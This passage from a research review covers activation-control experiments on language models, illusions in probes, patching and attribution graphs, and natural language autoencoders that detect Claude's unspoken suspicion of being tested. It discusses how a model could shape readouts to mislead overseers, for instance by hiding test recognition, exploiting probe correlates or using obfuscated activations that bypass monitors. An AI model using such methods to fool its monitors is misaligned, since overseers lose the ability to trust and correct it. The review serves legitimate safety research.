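A model can succeed at explicit control without any access to its own activations, and a person who read the same examples as the model could do just as well. If all the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, the model can write another sentence about helping people, and the words alone will produce the right activations.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and argue that a proper test needs "privileged access". The model's internal states must encode the quantity it has to control, so that the model could work it out but an observer who reads only the model's inputs and outputs can't. They compare this to hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer from your face or from what you say.

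They have a good precedent for their suspicion. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Other researchers then found that the model tended to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model could judge the temperature equally well from the same text.

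The objection also applies to implicit control. A model that has seen the examples may plan to write a moral sentence, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations while it processes the sentence the researchers supplied. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the shift doesn't demonstrate access to internal states. But the shift still matters for the reliability of a readout. If planning a moral sentence raises a morality score while the visible text stays the same, the score is misleading whether or not the model has insight into its own workings.

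In their own experiment, Aoki and colleagues left out the examples. They told the model to maximise a score while writing the same fixed sentence on every turn, but didn't explain how the score was calculated. The score ranged from 0 to 100 and came from applying a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth to the model's activations. Each session lasted 50 turns. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models at five depths, with about 250 sentences for each property.

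Probe scores can drift as a conversation gets longer even if the model isn't controlling them, so each sentence went through three versions of the session. One rewarded a high probe score, one rewarded a low score, and the third used random numbers. In the sentiment sessions at the middle layer, the score rose in all three versions. Without the other two, the rise in the first would have looked like successful control.

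The main test was whether the probe's output ended higher when the feedback rewarded high scores than when it rewarded low ones. A parallel test made the same comparison for the model's answer to a question such as whether the sentence was positive or negative. Of 120 tests, 45 found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction: 24 of the 40 on sentiment, 13 of the 40 on moral acceptability and 8 of the 40 on truth. For the smaller Qwen3 model, 19 of 30 tests were significant, compared with only 6 for the larger one. Every effect was small, with a d below 0.5 or the equivalent for yes-or-no answers.

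Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so the 45 positive results are unlikely to be chance, but they are too small and scattered to count as reliable control. The experiment doesn't rule out such control, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model could have the ability and still fail this task. The task is also very hard, because the model gets one number per turn and has to discover which of thousands of dimensions affects it. Ji-An and colleagues point out that human and animal neurofeedback often continues for hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout both studies.

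The two studies therefore have different implications for a contained model. A model that knows nothing about the tool is in much the same position as the models in Aoki and colleagues' experiment, and has little control. But if it can guess that the tool is meant to detect something with an ordinary name, such as deception, it may not need to search.

### Thinking about aquariums

A model can control its activations far more easily when the prompt names the target. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word while writing or not to think about it. He then compared the activations on the copied sentence with the concept vector for that word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

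When Lindsey told a model to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared clearly in its activations at certain layers. The concept was weaker when the model was told not to think about aquariums, but usually still slightly above its normal level. Both prompts contained the word "aquariums", so its presence alone can't explain the difference. Every Claude model Lindsey tested, including the least capable, could change its activations this way.

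Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model that it would be rewarded, or punished, if it thought about the word. The results were very similar. This is a little closer to shaping because the model had to work out what to do from the consequences, though the prompt still told it which thought would have which consequence.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They measured how strongly ten concepts appeared while the models copied 50 neutral sentences, and compared this with copying under no instruction.

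Models could easily strengthen a concept in their activations when told to think about it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, this raised the concept by about 14 times the normal variation between sentences. Many models could also control how strongly they represented the concept. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to think about something at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the strengths fell in the right order essentially every time. Models had less precise control over timing, though they could concentrate a concept in the beginning, middle or end of a sentence when asked, and did best at the end. None could confine it to a particular layer.

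When told not to think about something, most models brought the concept back to roughly the level it had when nobody mentioned it, but hardly below that. For Llama 3.1 8B, the drop below the normal level was 0.43, compared with a rise of 14 on the same scale. There was little to remove, since a sentence about a crowded bus, for example, contains almost no trace of bread.

Lindsey's models had kept a trace of the forbidden concept, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which ignores an activation's length (the overall size of its numbers), whereas Kowalski and colleagues used projection, which is length times cosine similarity. To take invented numbers, an activation with length 10 and similarity 0.3 has a projection of 3, and so does one with length 6 and similarity 0.5.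 In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed somewhat towards the forbidden concept, but they were shorter, which brought the projection closer to normal. Whether a model counts as having "stopped thinking about" something therefore depends partly on which measure a researcher uses.

Larger models weren't better at controlling their activations. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the models ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, and Llama 3.1 8B scored highest despite being far less capable than many of the others. Within most families, the newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may have caused this, or that control may have moved into subtler forms that their measurements miss. In the second case, a low score would be poor evidence that a model lacks control.

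Models can develop this ability without being trained for it. Kowalski and colleagues tracked two Olmo models through training, using the intermediate versions that Olmo's developers publish. The combined score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, though no stage rewarded control over activations.

A model can also do this under some distraction. When Gemma 3 27B had to factor polynomials while thinking about a concept, the concept was still visible in its activations, but the effect weakened as the problems got harder and its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. On the hardest problems, the effect could have been zero. Being told to think about the concept didn't make its answers less accurate.

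*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines which internal states models can use deliberately. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which presents the same study, draws an analogy with people, contrasting automatic brain activity, such as controlling posture, with the kind we can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. According to the summary in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), the Gurnee paper identifies a small set of internal representations that models can put into words and use to reason, and finds that models can change them on instruction. For instance, a model asked to silently count the characters in each line of a passage had the correct number in its activations.

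Like the aquarium experiment, this is only limited evidence of deliberate control, because the researchers gave the instruction. It also fits Ji-An and colleagues' finding that meaningful directions were the easiest to control. Together, the studies suggest that a model has the most control over states that correspond to something it could say. Many of the properties that overseers care about, such as deception or awareness of a test, also have ordinary names, but Kowalski and colleagues think these two may be spread more widely through the activations and so be harder to control than a concept like bread. Their study tested only simple, concrete concepts.

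### From following instructions to shaping

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) has made some models harder for activation monitors to read. Baldelli and colleagues tested ten open-weight models without such training and found that they had only slight control over their activations, with consistent effects in three of them. Kowalski and colleagues found that instructions alone could also make a concept harder for monitors to detect, though the concealment was imperfect.

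In all these experiments the researchers gave the models a good deal of help that a contained model wouldn't normally have:

| Case | Source of the goal | What the model knows about the target | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji-An and colleagues | The prompt | Up to 256 labelled examples | Labels on the examples, none on the attempt |
| Aoki and colleagues | The prompt | Only what the scores reveal | A score after every turn |
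| Lindsey; Kowalski and colleagues | The prompt | The name of the concept | None |
| A contained model that shapes a readout | Its own reasons | Whatever it can infer about the tool | None, unless operators provide it |

The largest difference between this experiment and a model influencing its overseers is the goal. A model that thinks about aquariums when asked is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do. The experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. To influence its overseers, a model would need a reason of its own, such as wanting to pass a test, and would have to work out that changing its activations could help. Lindsey supplied that connection by promising the model rewards for thinking about a topic.

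Operators can keep a model from ever seeing its probe scores, which would prevent the trial and error that neurofeedback depends on. This would help less against a model that had guessed which concept the tool looks for, since the models in the copying experiments had strong control over their activations without any feedback.

The experiments also used concepts that the models didn't need for the task. Copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require a representation of bread, but deception may require the activity that a deception probe detects. Ji-An and colleagues' implicit control is closer to this case, because the supplied sentence could pull the activations away from the target, and the effects were much smaller there.

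In the release example, the model told the truth about its failed repair, so its low deception score could be accurate without the model having shaped its activations. To hide from the verbaliser that it had recognised a test, the model would have to keep that recognition out of the activations the tool reads while still using it to decide how to behave. Keeping bread out of a sentence about a bus is much easier, so success at it is weak evidence that a model could hide its recognition of a test.

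Researchers also interpret the existing measurements differently. Kowalski and colleagues regard theirs as minimum estimates, because they neither fine-tuned the models nor searched for the most effective prompts. Baldelli and colleagues think neurofeedback can help estimate an upper limit on the threat, because it gives models artificially easy conditions. These views are compatible, because a model with more training or better prompts could probably control its activations more precisely than these experiments found, while a contained model without instructions or feedback may never use the control it has.

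## How do probes and attribution graphs mislead, and could a model exploit that?

An interpretability illusion is a readout that looks like a sound explanation but misdescribes what the model computes. Such illusions misled researchers before anyone worried that a model might shape its readouts. The best-studied ones come from small or early networks that had no incentive to deceive, so they show how far a tool can go wrong by accident. They also suggest some of the faults a model could exploit to produce a false readout.

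### Illusions that nobody intended

Researchers often study a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to descriptions of events on particular dates, and in novels, to descriptions of someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who tried only one of these collections would have found a neat explanation of the neuron and missed the other two patterns.

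To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top results or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

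Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes, but mainly to the way BERT arranges its activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of sentences with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster at the far end changes with the dataset. They advise researchers to test an explanation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used one dataset assembled from many smaller ones, and studied neurons that predict one particular word, because such neurons should behave more consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

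Image researchers had already found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's answer, can mislead in a different way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a network should change when the network does. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

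Plain gradient maps, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the answer, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative influences along the way, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. In maps from two other methods, a bird remained recognisable after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, so someone judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative contributions had changed completely.

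*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether guided backpropagation passed the checks depended on the task. When images contained several objects, guided backpropagation highlighted the one that determined the correct label, and its maps looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network. The paper keeps the principle behind the original tests that a method can't explain a model if its output doesn't depend on that model.

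Interventions can also mislead, although they seem safer than pictures because they act on the model itself. For example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside a model and got "Sacramento". In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. They showed that copying only one direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

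Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three internal numbers and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third number carries the input to the output. The first also holds a copy of the input, but its weight is 0, so it has no effect. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose x is 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and the researchers patch in the activation from a run where x is 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if x were 5. The patch has used the variation in h₁, which normally has no effect, to switch on h₂, which is normally 0, yet the researchers appear to have found where the network keeps its input.

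Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something over, so that the next word should be "Mary". They then patched the model's activations to try to make it choose the wrong name. Patching one direction in an MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", on average. When they dropped the part of that direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly better at the task. By contrast, patching a direction in the model's main stream of activations reversed the preference on average, and still did so after the same correction.

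Some of the researchers who developed the method for finding these directions disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as a fact about how networks spread information across their activations. They applied the same correction to h₃ in the small network, which both sides agree carries the input. Only 20% of the patch's effect remained, with the output rising from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would make even a correct answer look like an illusion. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a consistent shift of about half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the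 answer.

The reply makes a persuasive case that the test can reject a good explanation. But the small network still supports the narrower point that a successful patch shows only what a direction can do when researchers move it. They need further evidence to show that the model uses that direction in an ordinary run.

### What a probe's score leaves open

A probe trained on h₁ in that network would recover the input perfectly, even though h₁ has no effect on the output. Its accuracy would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Real models can also contain information that they don't use. In the GPT-2 layer that Makelov and colleagues patched, at least three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions can't affect the layer's output. Wu and colleagues also cite research on a larger GPT-2 model in which activity strongly correlated with a concept sometimes had little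 or no effect on tasks involving that concept.

Even a high score from the laboratory's deception probe is therefore ambiguous. A model honestly summarising a fraud case has to represent deception to describe it, and the probe might respond to that representation.

A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property its builders wanted to detect. Suppose every deceptive example in its training set comes from a role-play and no honest example does. Let the activation be (d, s), where d is 1 if the text is deceptive and s is 1 if it is a role-play. With a bias of −3, a probe with weights (6, 0) detects deception and a probe with weights (0, 6) detects role-play. Both score the deceptive examples at σ(3), or about 0.95, and the honest ones at σ(−3), or about 0.05, so the researchers can't tell from this dataset which probe they have.

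Now suppose a model lies in an ordinary business report, so the activation is (1, 0). The deception probe gives 0.95 and the role-play probe gives 0.05. A probe with equal weights, (3, 3), would give 0.5. In the release example, a score of 0.08 is reassuring about the model's honesty in general only if the probe also recognises lies unlike those in its training set.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this problem is serious but not hopeless. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes probes that score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, meaning that a random deceptive text outscores a random honest one more than 96% of the time. The probes became very unreliable on text that differed from their training data. After Kumar added varied writing styles to the training set, they averaged about 0.98 on styles that were not in it. This worked for models with 4 billion and 27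 billion parameters. Probes trained on ordinary data had seemed to work less well on the larger model, which Kumar now attributes to the narrowness of that data.

The improvement is consistent with the example above. Once the training set includes honest role-plays and plain-prose lies, a probe that detects role-play no longer fits the data. But the builders have to think of the right features to vary, and writing style is only one of them.

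*Rift* (2026) tested whether a deception probe would work on a different model. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so *Rift* describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. A detector built on Qwen models could detect deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The signal also transferred to different ways of eliciting a lie and to other languages, with the strongest evidence for languages.

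These results make it less likely that such a probe has only learned a quirk of one model or one prompt. They are weaker evidence that it would work on a model that deceives for its own reasons. If researchers elicit all the lies, the probe could be responding to some trace of the elicitation, which many models and languages could easily share. A laboratory using the probe on a contained model would be relying on it in a situation with few, if any, confirmed examples.

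### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows more than a probe because its arrows represent influence on the output. But that influence is within a network that substitutes for the model, and Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways the graph can omit the most important step.

The substitute copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. The researchers say that failing to explain attention patterns makes their graphs essentially useless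 in many cases.

Error nodes can hide just as much. In one test, a prompt disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity may explain what the model did. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model made something up may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't know, but they had to suspect that something was missing before they could look for it.

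Pruning the graph removes more. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for. For a prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with the 27 left by a stricter one. The algorithm keeps whatever most influenced one chosen word, so it can discard a feature that had little effect on that word but a large effect on the rest of the answer.

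Feature names can mislead too, because they are based on the same kind of evidence as the explanations of BERT's neurons. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues still consider the names much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

In the release example, the graph's arrow from "test case fails" to "say failed" could be accurate but give the overseer little information about why the model was honest. If the model attended to the failed case because it recognised that it was being tested, the graph would miss that influence because it went through attention. If the recognition suppressed a feature for hiding failures, the graph wouldn't show that either.

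Interventions can check some of this. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the size of the effect on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in both networks. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. We can therefore trust a single arrow in the graph more than a long chain of them.

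Lindsey and colleagues explain that their method of intervention guarantees that effects in the layers before a chosen point match the graph's direct predictions, so some of these checks can't fail. They give most weight to changes in the model's final output, where a match isn't guaranteed.

Published graphs also make the method look better than it is. Lindsey and colleagues drew their case studies from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave satisfying graphs, and they call these cases a biased sample. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

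A missing feature is especially hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the graphs for about half of the poems contained features for the rhyme word before the model had started the line, a sign that it was planning ahead. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute network may have lacked the right features. An overseer faces the same uncertainty when a graph shows no sign that the model recognised a test.

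### Accident, selection and shaping

A falsely reassuring readout can be an accident, a product of training or selection, or something the model produced to reassure its overseers. All three look the same to the overseer, but the laboratory would need to respond to each differently.

Accidental errors don't systematically favour the model. A probe that responds to role-play will miss some lies and will also raise false alarms about honest fiction. A laboratory can estimate both error rates by testing the probe on cases with known answers, as long as those cases resemble the ones the laboratory cares about.

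Selection happens when people keep models, tools or results because the readouts look good. Adebayo and colleagues observe that visual appeal often guided the design of saliency methods, which would favour maps that look right whether or not they depend on the network. Selection can favour models that look safe in the same way. In the earlier calculation, 20% of models were unsafe, and 10% of the unsafe ones looked clean because the tool missed the problem. Suppose the laboratory retrains and retests any model with a bad readout, up to ten tests in all. Retraining never removes the fault, but each time it gives an unsafe model a fresh 10% chance of looking clean.

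An unsafe model then has a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of looking clean at least once. Practically all the safe models pass too, so

P(unsafe | clean within ten tests) = (0.2 × 0.65) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 14%.

The risk is more than five times the 2.6% found with a single test, even though no model has tried to influence anything. Actual retraining could carry a lower risk than this if it sometimes fixes the fault, or a higher one if it directly rewards clean readouts.

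The research nonprofit FAR.AI is more hopeful about combining lie detectors with training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), it reports early signs that detectors based on a model's internals hold up under adversarial pressure. If they proved robust enough, developers could use them to train models to be honest as well as to catch dishonest ones, though FAR.AI accepts that the research has not reached that point. Until it does, a laboratory has good reason to keep at least one readout that it doesn't use to train or select models.

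If a model deliberately exploited these faults, a readout would be least reliable when the model had something to hide, whereas an accidental fault affects honest and dishonest reports alike. A probe that tracks a correlate of deception is probably the easiest to exploit, because the model could deceive people without the probe detecting it as long as the correlate was absent. The gaps in an attribution graph look harder to exploit, since a model has no obvious way to learn which parts of its computation the substitute network captures.

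*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside attackers altered models' activations so that monitors missed a behaviour, though this sometimes reduced performance. Internal states that mislead a monitor therefore exist, but the result doesn't show whether a model would find and use them without an attacker's help.

Researchers could distinguish the three origins by seeing what makes the error go away:

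| Origin | How the score of 0.08 could be misleading | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The probe's training set contained no lies of the kind this model tells | A probe with broader training data finds the problem, and the model's incentives make no difference |
| Selection | The laboratory retrained the model until the score fell | Versions saved before the retraining get high scores, or a probe that played no part in it still finds the problem |
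| Shaping | The model lowered the score in order to be released | The score changes with what the model expects the score to lead to |

The clearest test for shaping would be to reverse the consequences. Researchers could give a model the same task twice, telling it once that a low deception score leads to release and once that a high score does. Because both prompts mention deception, the word itself couldn't explain a difference in the scores. The task should involve a lie that researchers can verify independently, because the prompt might also change how honest the model is. If the text stays the same but the score moves in whichever direction leads to release, the model's expectations are affecting the readout. An accidental or selected error should be about the same in both versions.

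Aoki and colleagues ran neurofeedback sessions with a similar design, rewarding high scores in one version and low scores in another. But they told the model to maximise its reward, so a positive result could just mean that it followed instructions. A test for shaping would have to leave the model to decide whether to try to change the score.

Selection and shaping may also be hard to tell apart. Training that rewards clean readouts could produce a model with a fixed habit that happens to look clean, or one that has learned to work out what a readout is for and respond accordingly. Changing the prompt to reverse the readout's consequences would expose the second model but not the first, whose readout would look equally clean under both prompts.

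Neuron 221, the saliency maps and the GPT-2 patch are not cases of shaping, because those networks had nothing to gain from a researcher's mistake. Lindsey's experiment with incentives comes closer, because the promise of a reward changed an internal state. But the models had no reason to mislead anyone, and he told them which thought would earn the reward. None of these experiments shows a model changing a readout for its own reasons and without such help, as an observed case of shaping would require. If the reversal test found no shaping, that would be weak evidence that a model can't do it, because a model able to work out what a readout is for might recognise the test and leave its score alone.

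## How far can readouts written in plain language be trusted?

Probes and attribution graphs can mislead their users, but they produce numbers and diagrams that someone still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces finished sentences, including some about what a model believes or intends. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, along with trained NLAs for several open models, and outside researchers have since tested how much of the text is true.

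### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA pairs its verbaliser with a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the text without seeing the original. Both start as copies of the model under study. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have contained a good deal of information about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a list of numbers. They insert the activation in place of the numbers that would normally represent one of the prompt's tokens. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor runs these passages through a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, then uses a simple calculation to turn the result into an estimate of the original activation. In the main tests on three Claude models, that layer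 was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Plain copies of the model can't translate activations into text or back. Before training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with worked examples. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read the same passages and listed what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next word. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. The researchers acknowledge that the lists, which are one model's guesses about another, introduce unknown biases.

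Reinforcement learning follows, in which the verbaliser tries out descriptions and receives a reward for each. In its basic form the reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time, from the verbaliser's latest descriptions.

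The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean activation would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. In an invented example, the original activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the rebuilt one is (0.8, 0.6), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the squared error averages 0.08 across activations and their squared distance from the mean activation averages 0.40, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the worked examples and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

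### What the training rewards

The reward measures how closely the reconstructor's numbers match the original ones, so a sentence raises it only by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the sentence is true. An FVE of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the claims in the text are true.

The reward doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs without the worked examples, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The examples now give the verbaliser a readable style to start from, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from that style. Writing quality still declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough training the two models would probably develop a private code, a possibility the next section examines.

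The verbaliser could also earn a high reward by copying the text the model had just read. The 500-token limit prevents it from copying everything, because the training activations come from longer texts, but NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows how little the reward depends on truth. They trained two NLAs for the same Qwen model, changing only the worked examples, which were plausible for one and implausible for the other. The two finished with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Before reinforcement learning, the first NLA's figure had been 21%, so its claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. The judge was probably strict, and nobody has established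 its accuracy, but the FVEs don't depend on it.

NLA text still became more informative in other respects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could tell in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

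### Signs that Claude suspected a test

For a release decision, the most important NLA results concern whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined transcripts from seven evaluations of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. For each transcript, they produced NLA text at 50 random tokens of Claude's response, and another model checked each text for signs that Claude knew it was being evaluated. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of its texts showed such signs. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 texts they graded by hand.

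For comparison, the researchers took 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude for programming. Two came out positive, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, so the researchers treated rates up to about 5% as noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced any suspicion. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, Anthropic reports a rate of 26%.

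These percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as positive if even one of its texts does. If each of 50 texts independently had a one in a thousand chance of being positive, about 5% of transcripts would be positive (1 − 0.999^50). Under the same assumption, the 16% rate that Anthropic found in its test of destructive actions would require only about one positive text in 290. An overseer who reads a single NLA paragraph, as in the release example, could easily miss a suspicion that appears so rarely.

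The method also missed suspicion that Claude had put into words. In the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, so they often missed the few sentences in which Claude mentioned a test. But even the NLA text for tokens right next to those sentences showed no awareness of a test, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

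Nobody can check these results against what Claude really believed. If Claude conceals its suspicions, its own statements can't settle the matter, and its activations need an interpreter, which is the very tool in question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that ought to make suspicion more or less likely, and looked at whether the NLA measure moved the same way:

- **Tests and ordinary use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on real conversations.
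- **Steering.** The researchers compared Claude's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested with those on a similar prompt without that statement. They added the difference to its activations in six evaluations, which raised the measure in all six, and subtracting it lowered the measure in all six.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

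The results agree with one another, but the steering test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers added the difference at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The verbaliser may therefore have partly described the change they made.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that all three tests show only that some internal state differs between evaluations and ordinary use. The measure would have moved in the same way if that state represented an artificial-sounding prompt or the format of a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, one text that the grader counted as showing awareness of evaluation contained the words "Consistent with swebench task format". Claude could recognise a familiar format without concluding anything about who was watching or what was at stake.

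Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. They don't claim that the rates measure how strongly Claude believes it is being tested, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude puts the chance of a test at 20%. They also considered asking Claude afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation, but Claude could then reread the whole transcript and notice clues it had overlooked at the time, or it could lie. A verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less material for fresh guesses, and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully. The researchers offer this argument as speculation, and a verbaliser could still guess from that one activation.

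### Invented details

NLA text often contains confabulation, meaning fluent, specific claims that the activation or its context doesn't support. Researchers can detect the simplest kind by comparing the text with the passage the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split texts from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check each one against the passage.

The NLA got broad themes right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly identified records of the Joseon dynasty as the subject, but it also claimed that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that didn't appear there. Most false claims were similarly related to the passage. When the researchers compared the NLA's texts for the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true than isolated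 ones.

Both patterns help a reader, but neither is a reliable test. Themes are safer partly because they rule out less. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which the claim is true. In base 2, a claim true of half of all activations carries 1 bit, and one true of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. "The model is processing text" is always true, so it carries 0 bits. An overseer who wants to know why a model admitted a failure needs a fairly specific claim, which is the kind the NLA most often gets wrong. Repetition is limited as evidence because the same verbaliser writes about every token, so a habit in how it writes could produce the same error many times.

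Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a "substantial" rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When they trained new NLAs for three open models by the same recipe, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved.

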